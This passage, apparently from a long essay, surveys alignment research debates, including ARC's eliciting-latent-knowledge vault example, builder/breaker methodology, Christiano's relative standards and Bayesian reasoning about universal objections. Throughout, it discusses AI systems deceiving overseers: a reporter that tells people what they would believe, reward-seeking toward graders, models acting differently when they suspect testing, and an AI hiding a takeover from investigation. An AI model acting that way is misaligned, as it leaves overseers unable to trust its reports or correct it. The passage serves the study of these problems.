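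Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, because each contains a small share of the world's people, who agree only partly about what they want and have trouble coordinating. They argued that AIs don't have these limits. People want things that are very hard to achieve, so developers will keep building more capable AIs, and eventually some will be able to overpower everyone.

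This is the kind of answer Grace asked for, since it identifies a difference between the cases and makes it a premise of the argument. But one reader applied the revised argument to soldiers. In the sixteenth century, 168 Spaniards began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and a modern force could presumably do it with fewer. The argument would then imply that, as weapons keep improving, a single soldier will eventually be able to take over the world. No soldier can, because other soldiers have the new weapons too and most of them do not want a coup. To answer this objection, a defender of the argument has to add that AIs will band together against people, or that one AI will become far more powerful than the rest. Jenner and Treutlein discuss both possibilities, and it is not obvious that either will happen.

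*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that the comparison should be with governments. The most powerful organisations should pose the greatest danger, and the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. A parity test needs a case whose answer both sides agree on, and governments meet that requirement less well than corporations. Several governments have enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity and have come close to using them by mistake. If the argument implies that governments are extremely dangerous, many people would agree.

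Grace's argument about corporations, even if correct, would remove one reason to expect a catastrophe but wouldn't provide a method of alignment. Grace concluded only that it was hard to see how anyone could think a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Who has to prove what

Yudkowsky's defenders can say that Christiano holds the list to the wrong standard. Yudkowsky introduces it as a set of true things that contradict false things various people believe. He answers, for example, people who hope to train an AI on examples of good behaviour and people who hope to keep it in a box. On this view, an item succeeds if it defeats the hope it was written for, even if it doesn't cover every future variation. Christiano grants that the list may not have been meant to address the most serious hopes, but says that anyone estimating the chance of disaster still has to address them.

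The defence also includes a claim about the burden of proof. In Section C, Yudkowsky compares AI developers unfavourably with engineers checking an ordinary bridge. He writes that in a world that was going to survive, the people in charge would look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving others to prove them wrong. If somebody warned of a danger to the whole planet, they would respond with a plan or a reason it would not happen, rather than ask how anyone could be sure.

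Yudkowsky is right that developers should bear the burden of proof when the decision is whether to switch a dangerous system on. An inspector may close a bridge without proving that it will collapse, and the builder of a machine that might kill everyone should face a standard at least that strict. The burden is different when the decision is whether to fund research. Research can waste money or create false confidence, but people can pursue a doubtful idea for years without running the dangerous system. Someone who wants to abandon the research because it cannot succeed therefore has to show that later versions will fail too. Yudkowsky also predicts that present methods will almost certainly kill everybody, and a prediction that confident needs support of its own, which gaps in the developers' case do not provide.

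### Learning in advance, four years on

By 2026 researchers could study much more capable systems, which gives some evidence about whether they can learn about dangerous failures before the critical try.

One failure researchers wanted to detect was *reward-seeking*, in which an AI does whatever it believes its grader will reward. This is hard to distinguish from helpfulness. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers one way of writing loops, and starts to write them that way. It may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that the user prefers them that way too. To separate the two explanations, Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), used invented documents to train each model to believe that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. A model that does what the grader wants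 is probably seeking reward rather than trying to help.

This favours Christiano on the question of learning in advance, because researchers predicted a failure and found a way to measure it without waiting for a system that could kill people. Højmark and colleagues also suggest that planting conflicting beliefs could reveal other tendencies that are normally hidden when models suspect they are being tested. A much more capable model might detect the planted beliefs, so a method that works on weaker models might fail at the critical try.

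The suspicion limits what developers can learn, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. This is a mild form of the difficulty Yudkowsky described in item 13. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces the report, says the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on such oversight.

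The warning supports Yudkowsky on how much developers will learn from tests, since tests could become less informative just as the systems become more dangerous. But it is based on interviews with 25 experts, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement. The evidence supports Christiano on when the problem appears. Højmark and colleagues note that models' suspicion that they are being tested already interferes with measurements. People can still study those models safely, so researchers can work on the problem now.

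Even if experiments can teach researchers what they need to know, developers may not wait for the results. In his reply, Christiano said he thought that experiments could do a lot to solve the scientific problem, but that the institutional problem was much worse. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before they build something dangerous.

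## How the Alignment Research Center handles a counterexample that defeats everything

Soares raised the same objection against plan after plan to persuade other researchers that they were avoiding the hard part of the problem. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, routinely look for such objections, and they decided early on what they would conclude if an objection defeated every plan. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the method in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an example about a vault.

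### A diamond on camera

An AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. It uses a *predictor*, a network that takes a sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI looks for actions whose videos they would rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the forecast video would still look good.

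But a predictor that correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show must represent, somewhere in its calculations, that the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They could train it on easy cases, where people can be confident about what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones.

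Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points and finds the diamond in a robber's bag. The *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe, and reports that. In easy cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers. If the trainers make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistake. In hard cases it reports that the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so.

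This is a precise version of the worry that overseers cannot mark down faults they do not notice. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the training rules out the human simulator, which is enough for a counterexample under their rules. Saying that training on people's answers always produces a human simulator would prove too much. A trainee radiologist who learns from a senior doctor's labels could learn to predict the doctor's opinion, but many trainees learn to find tumours.

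### How a round works

Their research game has a builder, who proposes ways to train the reporter, and a breaker, who tries to defeat them. One person can play both parts. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which it might fail, including how the AI and the people in it think.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case.
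4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible, for instance by asking for details until it contradicts itself.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker doesn't have to show that a case is likely. In the main test case, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), but their nets contain different variables. Real AIs will be much messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that such an AI is possible, and that a strategy that fails on it will probably fail on messier ones too.

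Step 5 gives the builder some protection. Christiano once imagined an AI that simulated the world atom by atom, then realised that this was impossible because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself. But the same difficulty arose again in a more modest version of the story, where the AI only used a lower-level model than people do.

The breaker has much less freedom over what counts as a failure. The AI has to understand the question, which it shows by predicting how people use the words in it. Its answer has to be unambiguously wrong about something concrete. The AI also has to know that the answer is wrong, as it does when it predicts the video using the fact that a theft occurred but reports that no theft took place.

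These rules rule out several universal objections. A breaker can't win by arguing that behaviour is never enough to establish what people value, because the questions are about diamonds and cameras rather than values. A breaker also can't win by arguing that no program can foresee every harm. If a thief's plan is in a cipher that the predictor can't break, the reporter isn't hiding anything by failing to mention the plan. Step 3 excludes other objections, because if nobody can say what a good reporter would do in a test case, the task is at fault, not the strategy.

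The human simulator satisfies all of these rules. The diamond is plainly gone, the predictor used that fact, and we can describe a reporter that would have told people. The breaker therefore argues that training may fail to find a reporter that could exist, which is more useful to know than that no reporter is perfect. The rules depend on an undefined word, "know". Christiano and colleagues admit this, but answer that every strategy so far has failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the AI knew.

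### One counterexample, many strategies

The builder usually starts with a broad idea, and the breaker looks for a case that defeats every version of it. The builder fills in details only if the breaker has trouble finding one. Christiano later held Yudkowsky to a similar standard.

After easy questions fail, the builder first proposes having a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then answer the questions truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. Someone watching might check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notice nothing, so a reporter that imitated the watcher would be wrong. A reporter that checked all hundred would answer correctly, but it would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

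The next idea is to have AI assistants teach people the physics, using debate or a similar scheme. Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave the details of these schemes vague, because they think one counterexample defeats them all. They even assume the assistants are honest. The predictor gained its knowledge through training, which adjusted numbers until the forecasts were right. People may need far more computing power to reach the same knowledge through experiments and arguments they can follow. The builder can't use that much, because a solution must require only slightly more computing power than training the unsafe AI.

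The builder then suggests searching directly for the changes to people's understanding of the world that would best help them predict the videos. The breaker answers that the best understanding may not include the concept of a diamond, so people could predict every pixel and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

At this point Christiano and colleagues say they are not necessarily stuck. They compare the situation to aliens handing us the code of a simulation we live in. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code's rules, but with the code in hand they might recognise much sooner which parts correspond to familiar things. Still, nobody has described how to recognise the right correspondence in every case, so the builder has to turn to the remaining strategies, which penalise features that a human simulator seems likely to have.

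| Penalise reporters that | How a bad reporter could win anyway |
|---|---|
| are complicated | The predictor is so large that translating it is more complicated than imitating a person |
| need a lot of computation | The training cases are easy for a person to reason about, so imitation is cheap |
| rely on the predictor's final steps | A robber has already fixed the camera, so what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
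| would work with many different predictors | The reporter memorises the one predictor it is meant to work with |
| give inconsistent answers across cases | The reporter learns to keep its story consistent |

So far this shows only that each strategy fails in some case, and the cases might differ. The penalty on complexity fails if the predictor is huge, and the penalty on working with many predictors fails if the predictor is easy to memorise. Christiano and colleagues found that one predictor could be both, although the two properties sound like opposites. For example, a model of physics can follow a few simple laws and still contain an enormous number of atoms. The breaker can therefore sometimes merge separate counterexamples into one that defeats several strategies.

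The Alignment Research Center did not reach a counterexample that defeats everything. It calls its argument against the consistency penalty "very far from watertight" and says that after all this work it was no longer clear that the problem had any fundamental difficulty.

### What it would mean to lose every round

Christiano and colleagues hope the game will end in one of two ways. The builder may find a strategy that seems to work on paper, which researchers can then start to test. Or the breaker may find a case that defeats every strategy they can think of and undermines their belief that the problem ought to be solvable. Such a case would be a discovery about the problem rather than evidence against the last proposal in particular.

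Christiano calls these "hard cases", simple situations in which it feels inevitable that the AI will deceive people and resist correction. When all his ideas look doomed, he tries to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. He regards a good account as a second way for his research to succeed. In 2021 he guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure. He put the chance at about 50% that the reporter problem is solvable in the worst case.

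A hard case would mainly be useful for showing which extra assumption about real AIs a working method needs. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem about bank computers helped engineers in the same way. A hard case would not prove that alignment is impossible, because it would cover only the strategies people had thought of and might describe an AI that nobody will ever build.

### Whether the game leads researchers astray

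In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski treats the game as cooperative and says a good counterexample should rule out as many similar proposals as possible. A narrow technical objection is therefore encouraging, since a breaker who could have defeated the whole approach should have done so. On this view, a sound universal objection would be the breaker's best move.

Turner replied that the game pushes researchers into "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space", because each time they accept a speculative danger, they give up the simple methods it might affect and design something more elaborate. For example, if they hear that an AI might learn to model its own training process, they conclude that ordinary training on rewards won't work, instead of asking which training settings would cause the AI to do this. The Alignment Research Center concedes part of this on its home page, where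 it says its approach could entirely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

Demski answered that the builder can respond with an argument or an experiment, and that the game can also handle probabilities. If a plan needs at least one head in ten coin tosses, the breaker can point out that all ten might be tails. The chance of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of tosses, the builder could ignore the possibility. On this view, researchers who treat every counterexample as final are playing badly. Turner agreed that the complaint was about how people seemed to play the game.

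This is a better defense of Demski's version of the game than of ARC's. Christiano and colleagues say that a strategy must not fail in any possible case, however unlikely, so their builder can't reply that ten tails are improbable. They accept this strict rule partly because they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment, and partly because they fear that a method could stop working soon after AIs reach human level, too late to replace it. Demski also admitted to a bias against experiments, because it is hard to learn what lies over the next hill by examining this side of it.

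In the same exchange, Turner objected that one of Demski's arguments proved too much. Demski had suggested that a large enough network might contain, before any training, a part that models the training process and aims to score well. Turner pointed out that this argument would count against any loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise), even a perfect one, so none would be safe. Turner granted that this did not make the argument less credible, but doubted that Demski believed the conclusion. Demski had already given a way to avoid it, by using a loss function that examines the network's internals as well as its outputs.

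### ARC's work since the report

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why the diamond appears safe on camera, then checking in each new case whether it appears safe for the same reason. Nobody would have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. The proposal requires a way to find such reasons inside a network, and most of ARC's later work is on that problem.

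*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the goal to estimating how often an AI would do something catastrophic more efficiently than by testing it on random inputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is 10^−18, so random testing would need about 10^18 runs to find one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. In a real network the structure may be far too complicated for people to understand, so Neyman and colleagues want an algorithm that can use the structure without anyone having to understand it. That would help with the objection that science is slower than training, but only if a computer can find the explanation with about as much compute as training took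 to find the network.

Some insiders doubted the agenda would work. After leaving ARC, Matolcsi asked in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) how an algorithm would tell facts that need no explanation, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", from facts that might conceal deception, such as that an AI always behaves well when asked. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to take only facts about the outside world as given. He agreed that this makes the plan look more ambitious.

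ARC's results so far are a long way from covering a frontier model. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, January 2026) reported that, in a set of small trained networks, the largest ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and that serious attempts to understand one with 432 had failed. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, May 2026) described a method that estimates the average output of certain networks without running them, and more accurately than sampling does. Those networks were untrained, and Hilton expects trained ones to be much harder.

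In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced his return as executive director and gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding those explanations is tractable. The human simulator also remains a problem. In the comments, Christiano suggests asking how likely it is that an investigation of some incident would turn up something horrible. An AI that could hide a takeover from any investigation would pass that test, because the test still depends on what people would see. He says the answer will need more philosophical work, which ARC has mostly put off until it can find explanations. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists the check for abnormal reasons as optional.

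In December 2026 ARC faced a counterexample to one of its own conjectures. Its central belief, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any computation with random inputs, some method that works from the computation's structure estimates the average output at least as well as sampling does. ARC had also conjectured that such a method can always do strictly better. The average squared error from n samples is proportional to 1/n, so its sum over all n is infinite. The stronger conjecture was that a structural method can always keep the corresponding sum finite.

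Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that they had found methods that did this for several kinds of problem and were about to publish when an internal OpenAI model found a case in which no method can. They checked the proof in Lean, concluded that the case was a real obstacle, not a loophole in the wording, and then worked out what it covered. It ended a line of research that had taken about a person-year, which they now consider a strategic mistake, partly because they should have expected AI to settle the question soon. But it did not refute the matching sampling principle, and they consider it only slight evidence against the agenda as a whole.

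That reading of the result seems fair, but it is also convenient for ARC. The stronger conjecture was attractive because it might have replaced the word "mechanistic", which ARC uses for its structural methods but has never formally defined. Without a definition, it is hard to say what would refute the surviving principle. Still, Christiano thinks that if the agenda fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of his return.

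## Requiring a method to work whenever any method could

The Alignment Research Center rejects a strategy as soon as somebody describes a possible case in which it fails. This is an *absolute standard*, because it asks for a scheme that works in every situation. A *relative standard* asks for a scheme that works in every situation where some scheme would. If W(s, w) stands for "scheme *s* works in situation *w*", the two standards are:

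∃s ∀w W(s, w) (absolute)

∃s ∀w [∃s′ W(s′, w) → W(s, w)] (relative)

"Works" has to mean that the AI does something useful and nobody is harmed. If avoiding harm were enough, leaving the AI switched off would work everywhere, and there would be no difference between requiring a method to work everywhere and requiring it to work whenever any method could.

If a critic describes a situation in which an AI can persuade any judge of anything, and every scheme fails there, then no scheme can meet the absolute standard. A scheme can still meet the relative standard, which only requires it to work in situations where some scheme would. Similarly, a driving examiner fails a learner who hits a parked car, but not one whose car is hit by a falling tree that no driver could have avoided. To show that a scheme doesn't meet the relative standard, the critic has to describe a situation in which it fails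 and another scheme works.

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano looks for an alignment scheme with no plausible story of failure. One reader compared this to a standard technique in computer science, in which you keep a list of counterexamples, find a scheme that handles all of them, look for a new counterexample, and repeat until you can't find one. This procedure can't succeed if the list includes a situation that no scheme can handle. To avoid this, Christiano adds an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible and discards the stories that violate it. His example is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, roughly that people with equally capable AIs on their side could do whatever a hostile AI could do to gain influence.

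Making an assumption about the world has much the same effect as the relative standard, but it is easier to defend because researchers can look for evidence that the assumption is true. The relative standard excludes a situation because no method would work in it, but that doesn't make the situation less likely.

### Doing nearly as well as the best forecaster

Learning theorists have used relative standards for decades. Suppose ten forecasters predict each morning whether it will rain, and you have to choose one to follow. You know nothing about the forecasters or the weather. No method can promise that you will usually be right, because all ten may be hopeless. But a method called Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, promises that you will do nearly as well as the best of them:

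1. Give every forecaster a weight of 1.
2. Each morning, pick a forecaster at random, with chances in proportion to the weights.
3. Each evening, multiply the weight of every forecaster who was wrong by a fixed number below 1.

Your regret is the number of mistakes you make minus the number the best forecaster makes. With N forecasters, T days and a well-chosen number in step 3, your expected regret is at most

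√(T ln N / 2)

whatever the weather does. For ten forecasters and 1,000 days this comes to about 34 extra mistakes (the number in step 3 is then about 0.87). With a million forecasters it is only about 83. Regret per day falls towards zero as the days go by. Someone who objects that weather is unpredictable may be right, but that is no criticism of Hedge, since the best forecaster would suffer too.

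### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that competes with every possible program. Suppose you want something that is easy to check once you have it, such as the factors of a large number. Run all programs side by side, giving a program that is ℓ bits long a share 2^−ℓ of the computer's time. Check whatever they output, and stop at the first correct answer. If some program would produce an answer, and you could check it, in t steps altogether, the search finishes within about

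2^ℓ × t

steps. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the number you want to factor. Up to a constant factor, then, Levin's search is as fast as the best factoring program anyone will ever write, even though nobody knows what that program is.

Almost everything that matters in practice is in the constant. A program of 100 bits is about as long as a dozen typed characters, much shorter than a useful program. But 2^100 is about 10^30, so even if the program ran in a millionth of a second, the search could take 40 quadrillion years.

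The search also works only if the searcher can reliably recognise a correct answer and wrong attempts do no harm. A developer who ran every possible AI design until one turned out to be aligned would meet neither condition, because many of the designs would be hostile and the developer would have no reliable way to tell which.

### Keeping up with an unaligned AI

Christiano compares an aligned AI with an *unaligned benchmark*, the system that developers could build if they ignored the danger. He rejects a scheme if he can tell a plausible story in which the resulting AI is badly misaligned or is not competitive with the benchmark. So an aligned AI doesn't have to predict the weather a year ahead if no AI could. But he uses the benchmark only to judge how useful an AI must be, and doesn't excuse an AI for deceiving its developers even if the benchmark would have deceived them too.

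The extra cost of the aligned system is sometimes called the *alignment tax*. Christiano points out that it matters whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times as much as the benchmark or 101 times as much, even though a theorist might be content to show that the factor is at most some constant. He expects that researchers will have to measure it. If Neyman and colleagues can explain a network with as much computing power as it took to train, the tax will be 100%, which they call a small price for avoiding catastrophe. It would be small for the world as a whole, but a company whose rivals weren't paying it might disagree.

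### Knowing whatever the AI knows

The objections about overseers assume that a smart enough AI knows things its overseers do not. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano accepts that no fixed overseer could know everything that every program knows, because programs can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. He therefore lets the overseer grow with the AI. For a computation C that needs overseeing, A[C] is an overseer who may be slightly more powerful than C, such as a person judging a debate that runs longer when C is more complex. The method A is *universal* if A[C] is better informed than C for every C.

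This requires some way of saying what a computation believes. Christiano allows any reasonable one. For example, if a chess program sacrifices its queen, we might conclude that it believes the sacrifice wins. It also requires a way to compare beliefs. He can't ask for the overseer to be more accurate about everything, because even someone who learns a true fact will change some beliefs in the wrong direction. Instead he asks whom an onlooker would trust. Let 𝔼 stand for the onlooker's expectations and 𝔼ᴬ for the overseer's. The overseer *dominates* the AI if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what the two of them believe,

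𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ]

The onlooker hears that the overseer is 90% sure the diamond is still in the vault, while the AI's own calculations put the chance at 10%. If the overseer dominates the AI, the onlooker will settle on 90% and ignore the AI's figure. An onlooker who moves towards 10% thinks the AI may have noticed something that the overseer missed.

A universal overseer would answer the objection about persuasion. If C were plotting to trick A[C], the onlooker would not expect the plot to succeed. The onlooker could be wrong, but Christiano thinks a scheme only needs to remove our reason to expect disaster.

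The definition depends awkwardly on who the onlooker is. If Bob knows something that Alice doesn't, a debate that Alice judges can't be universal from Bob's point of view. An AI company and its customers could therefore disagree about whether an overseer is good enough. More seriously, nobody has found a universal overseer. Christiano listed several candidates, including debate, and thought none would plausibly qualify without further ideas. His later work on the vault describes how they might fail.

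### Accidents that no driver could avoid

Christiano applied a relative standard to safety in *learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defines a catastrophe as something so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian at 65 miles an hour on a residential street. He assumes that some policies never lead to a catastrophe, whatever happens in the world. The AI then has to earn as much reward as the best such policy in some class.

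A judge looks at records of what the AI saw and did, and marks some of them as catastrophic. One reader pointed out that the judge can't go by outcomes alone. If the world can do anything, it can kill the pedestrian whatever the car does, so the assumption that some policy is safe is false. Christiano's text already suggests a remedy, which is to mark a record only if the AI made a terrible decision and we had a right to expect it to handle what it observed, so the learner under the falling tree would pass.

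With unlimited computing power, a developer could meet this standard by running the AI through every possible environment before each real drive, penalising any catastrophe, and starting again until none occurred. Nobody can search that many environments. Christiano instead proposed a second AI that tries to invent environments where the first one fails, though he doubted that this could work on its own. Neyman and colleagues' plan for estimating the chance of a catastrophe started from a very similar scheme.

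### Two advisers, one of them honest

Suppose two AIs, X and Y, advise developers on whether a plan is safe. One is honest and the other wants the developers to choose a harmful plan. The developers can't tell which is which.

| | Situation 1: X is honest | Situation 2: Y is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Follow X | works | fails |
| Follow Y | fails | works |
| Toss a coin to choose an adviser | works half the time | works half the time |
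| Act only if X and Y agree | safe, but Y can block any plan | safe, but X can block any plan |

Each situation has a scheme that works in it, so the relative standard requires a single scheme that works in both. Neither following X nor following Y does. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives the developers a 50% chance of success in either situation, and a biased coin lowers that chance in one of them. Unless the developers find a way to tell X from Y, they cannot meet the relative standard, even though neither situation is hopeless. The objection that every scheme fails in some situation can therefore defeat the relative standard as well as the absolute one.

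Hedge avoids this difficulty because a bad forecast affects only one day. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell" in which a mistake is permanent. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know which is which. If heaven pays 1 a day and hell pays nothing, an agent that chooses at random has an expected regret of about T/2 after T days, so its expected regret per day stays at about 1/2 however long it learns.

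Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. Sometimes the assumption is hidden in the definition of regret, which some researchers measure by comparing an agent with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. By that measure, an agent succeeds even if its errors have left it with only equally bad options, because any option it picks is among the best available.

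### Comparing schemes that have the same information

One repair is to notice that "follow X" is a good choice in situation 1 only for someone who already knows that X is honest. It seems unfair to compare the developers with a person who has been lucky. A better comparison puts situations that the developers can't tell apart in advance into a group, I, and asks a scheme to work throughout a group only if some scheme would:

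∃s ∀I [∃s′ ∀w∈I W(s′, w) → ∀w∈I W(s, w)]

The two situations in the table form one group. If no scheme works in both, then the standard requires nothing there.

No universal objection can defeat this version. Developers can, by definition, tell the groups apart, so they could check which group they are in and use whatever scheme works throughout that group, if there is one. This policy is itself a scheme, and it meets the standard. But somebody still has to find the right scheme for each group. Yudkowsky has always argued that people would not find one in time, so he can accept the repaired standard without changing his mind.

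Developers can also move a method into a different group by giving it more information. Winer mentions that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals only which outputs it gives for which inputs. If somebody could do this to an AI's weights, an inspector might be unable to tell an honest model from one with a secret trigger. In the worst case, every method that only reads the finished weights would fail, and under the repaired standard none of those failures would count against the methods. ARC plans to watch the training process instead and record each piece of structure as it appears. When an objection defeats every method that has certain information, developers should ask what else they could find out before they conclude that nothing can be done.

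### Hedging and asking for help

Another repair, shown in the last row of the table, is to combine the schemes. If the developers act only when X and Y agree, at least one honest adviser has approved every plan they carry out. But the dishonest adviser can block all the good plans, so the combination may be safe but useless.

Combining schemes also gains little if they fail in the same situations, which is the problem Soares saw in plans that all assume there will be no sharp left turn. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively concludes that many of the techniques now in use share weaknesses, though with notable variation. Shared weaknesses make the world more dangerous, but they also make the relative standard easier to meet, because situations in which every method fails don't count.

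An agent facing heaven and hell could also ask someone who knows the way. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and its overall chance is the product of these, so a 99.9% chance in each of 1,000 rounds gives only about 37% overall. They prove that, in general, an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if an agent could learn the mentor's way of acting in a setting without catastrophes, an agent that can ask for help can also learn it in a dangerous setting, while asking less and less often.

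The 2025 paper extends this to agents that have to earn a reward as well as survive. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Both its average regret and the rate at which it asks approach zero over time. As with Levin's search, the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions along which situations can differ. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps when n is 1, and after 10^22 steps when n is 10.

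Regret in these results means how much worse the agent does than its mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into catastrophe has no regret. Plaut and colleagues have in mind mentors such as a doctor supervising surgical robots or a backup driver in an autonomous car, who usually know what to do. For an AI far more capable than its overseers, most of the problem is finding a mentor who knows what to do in unfamiliar situations.

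### Which schemes to compare

Whether a scheme meets the relative standard depends on the schemes it is compared with. Many schemes, including debate, use weaker AIs to help people check stronger ones. A reader of *My research methodology* objected that the helper has to be capable enough to be useful and simple enough for people to trust, and that there may be no such thing. Evolution may never have produced one between the first mammal, which was simple but too limited to help, and humans, who may be useful enough but are not simple. If the reader is right, every scheme that needs a helper fails. A defender of debate can reply that debate is no worse than its rivals, but only while all the rivals use helpers too. If someone found a scheme that worked without them, the reader's objection would be a fair one to raise against debate.

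It is also easy to set a relative standard that a useless method can pass. ARC's matching sampling principle is a relative standard because it compares a method with random testing. In the first version Neyman and colleagues considered, the method could read a short explanation of the network, and that explanation could simply state the network's average output. They now require the method to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network, so an explanation that states one answer is no longer enough.

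If no scheme works in any situation, then every scheme meets the relative standard. Two other readers of Christiano's post debated a similar point. One compared an AI that turns on its makers to a bridge that falls down as soon as it is finished, and said that most conceivable bridges would do that, but you could make money betting that real ones won't. The other replied that this argument relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet do the same for AI. If so, a scheme could be as good as any other that people know of and still fail every time, and its developers would have no reason to switch the AI on.

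## What an objection to every scheme is still evidence for

The relative standard leaves out situations in which every scheme fails. That is reasonable for someone choosing between schemes, since those situations give no reason to prefer one. But someone deciding whether to rely on alignment at all needs to know how likely those situations are, and a universal objection can be evidence about that.

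### How the odds change and the order does not

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after some new evidence, E:

P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E)

Here A stands for "scheme A works", P(A) is its probability before the evidence, P(E | A) is the chance of getting the evidence if A works, and P(E) is the chance of getting it overall. To compare A with another scheme, B, divide one formula by the other:

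P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

If the evidence is equally likely whichever scheme works, the last bracket is 1 and the ranking stays the same.

Suppose researchers think there is a 0.6 chance that alignment is solvable, meaning that people can find a working scheme in time. They give scheme A a 0.3 chance of working and scheme B 0.15, which leaves 0.15 for schemes nobody has proposed. (To keep the sums simple, at most one scheme works.) Somebody raises a universal objection, and a long search finds no answer to it. If alignment is solvable, the search had a 0.5 chance of finding nothing, whichever scheme works. If it isn't, the search was certain to find nothing. So

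P(E) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

and the chance that alignment is solvable falls to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The table also includes an alternative that the objection doesn't touch, such as a measure that doesn't rely on alignment, with a 0.25 chance of achieving the same result for the same effort.

| | Before the search | No answer found | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is solvable | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
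| A works | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B works | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| The alternative works | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A is still twice as likely to work as B, so the objection is no reason to switch from A to B. But the alternative, which was worse than A before the search, is now better. A defender of A can correctly reply that the objection applies just as much to B, but that doesn't answer anyone who prefers the alternative.

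The last column shows why a universal objection can be worth working on, since an answer would help every scheme. A real answer would still leave other problems, so it would not raise solvability to 1. The estimates after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result, also have to average to the original estimate, so anyone who would lower their estimate after a failed search has to raise it after a successful one. The search had a 0.7 chance of failing and a 0.3 chance of succeeding, and 0.7 × 0.214 + 0.3 × 0.5 gives A's original 0.3.

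"Unsolvable" in this example covers two possibilities. Suppose the initial 0.4 consisted of a 0.3 chance that a working scheme exists but people won't find it in time, and a 0.1 chance that no scheme could ever work. The failed search raises these to 0.43 and 0.14. Someone who began 90% sure that alignment is possible in principle is still 86% sure. An unanswered objection can therefore add a good deal of support to the redirection reading but only a little to the impossibility reading.

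### Objections that would go unanswered anyway

An unanswered objection is evidence only if it was more likely to go unanswered in a world where alignment is unsolvable. Suppose a critic says that every scheme might contain a flaw nobody has thought of. Nobody can rule this out, even for a scheme that will work perfectly, so the chance of finding no answer is 1 in either case:

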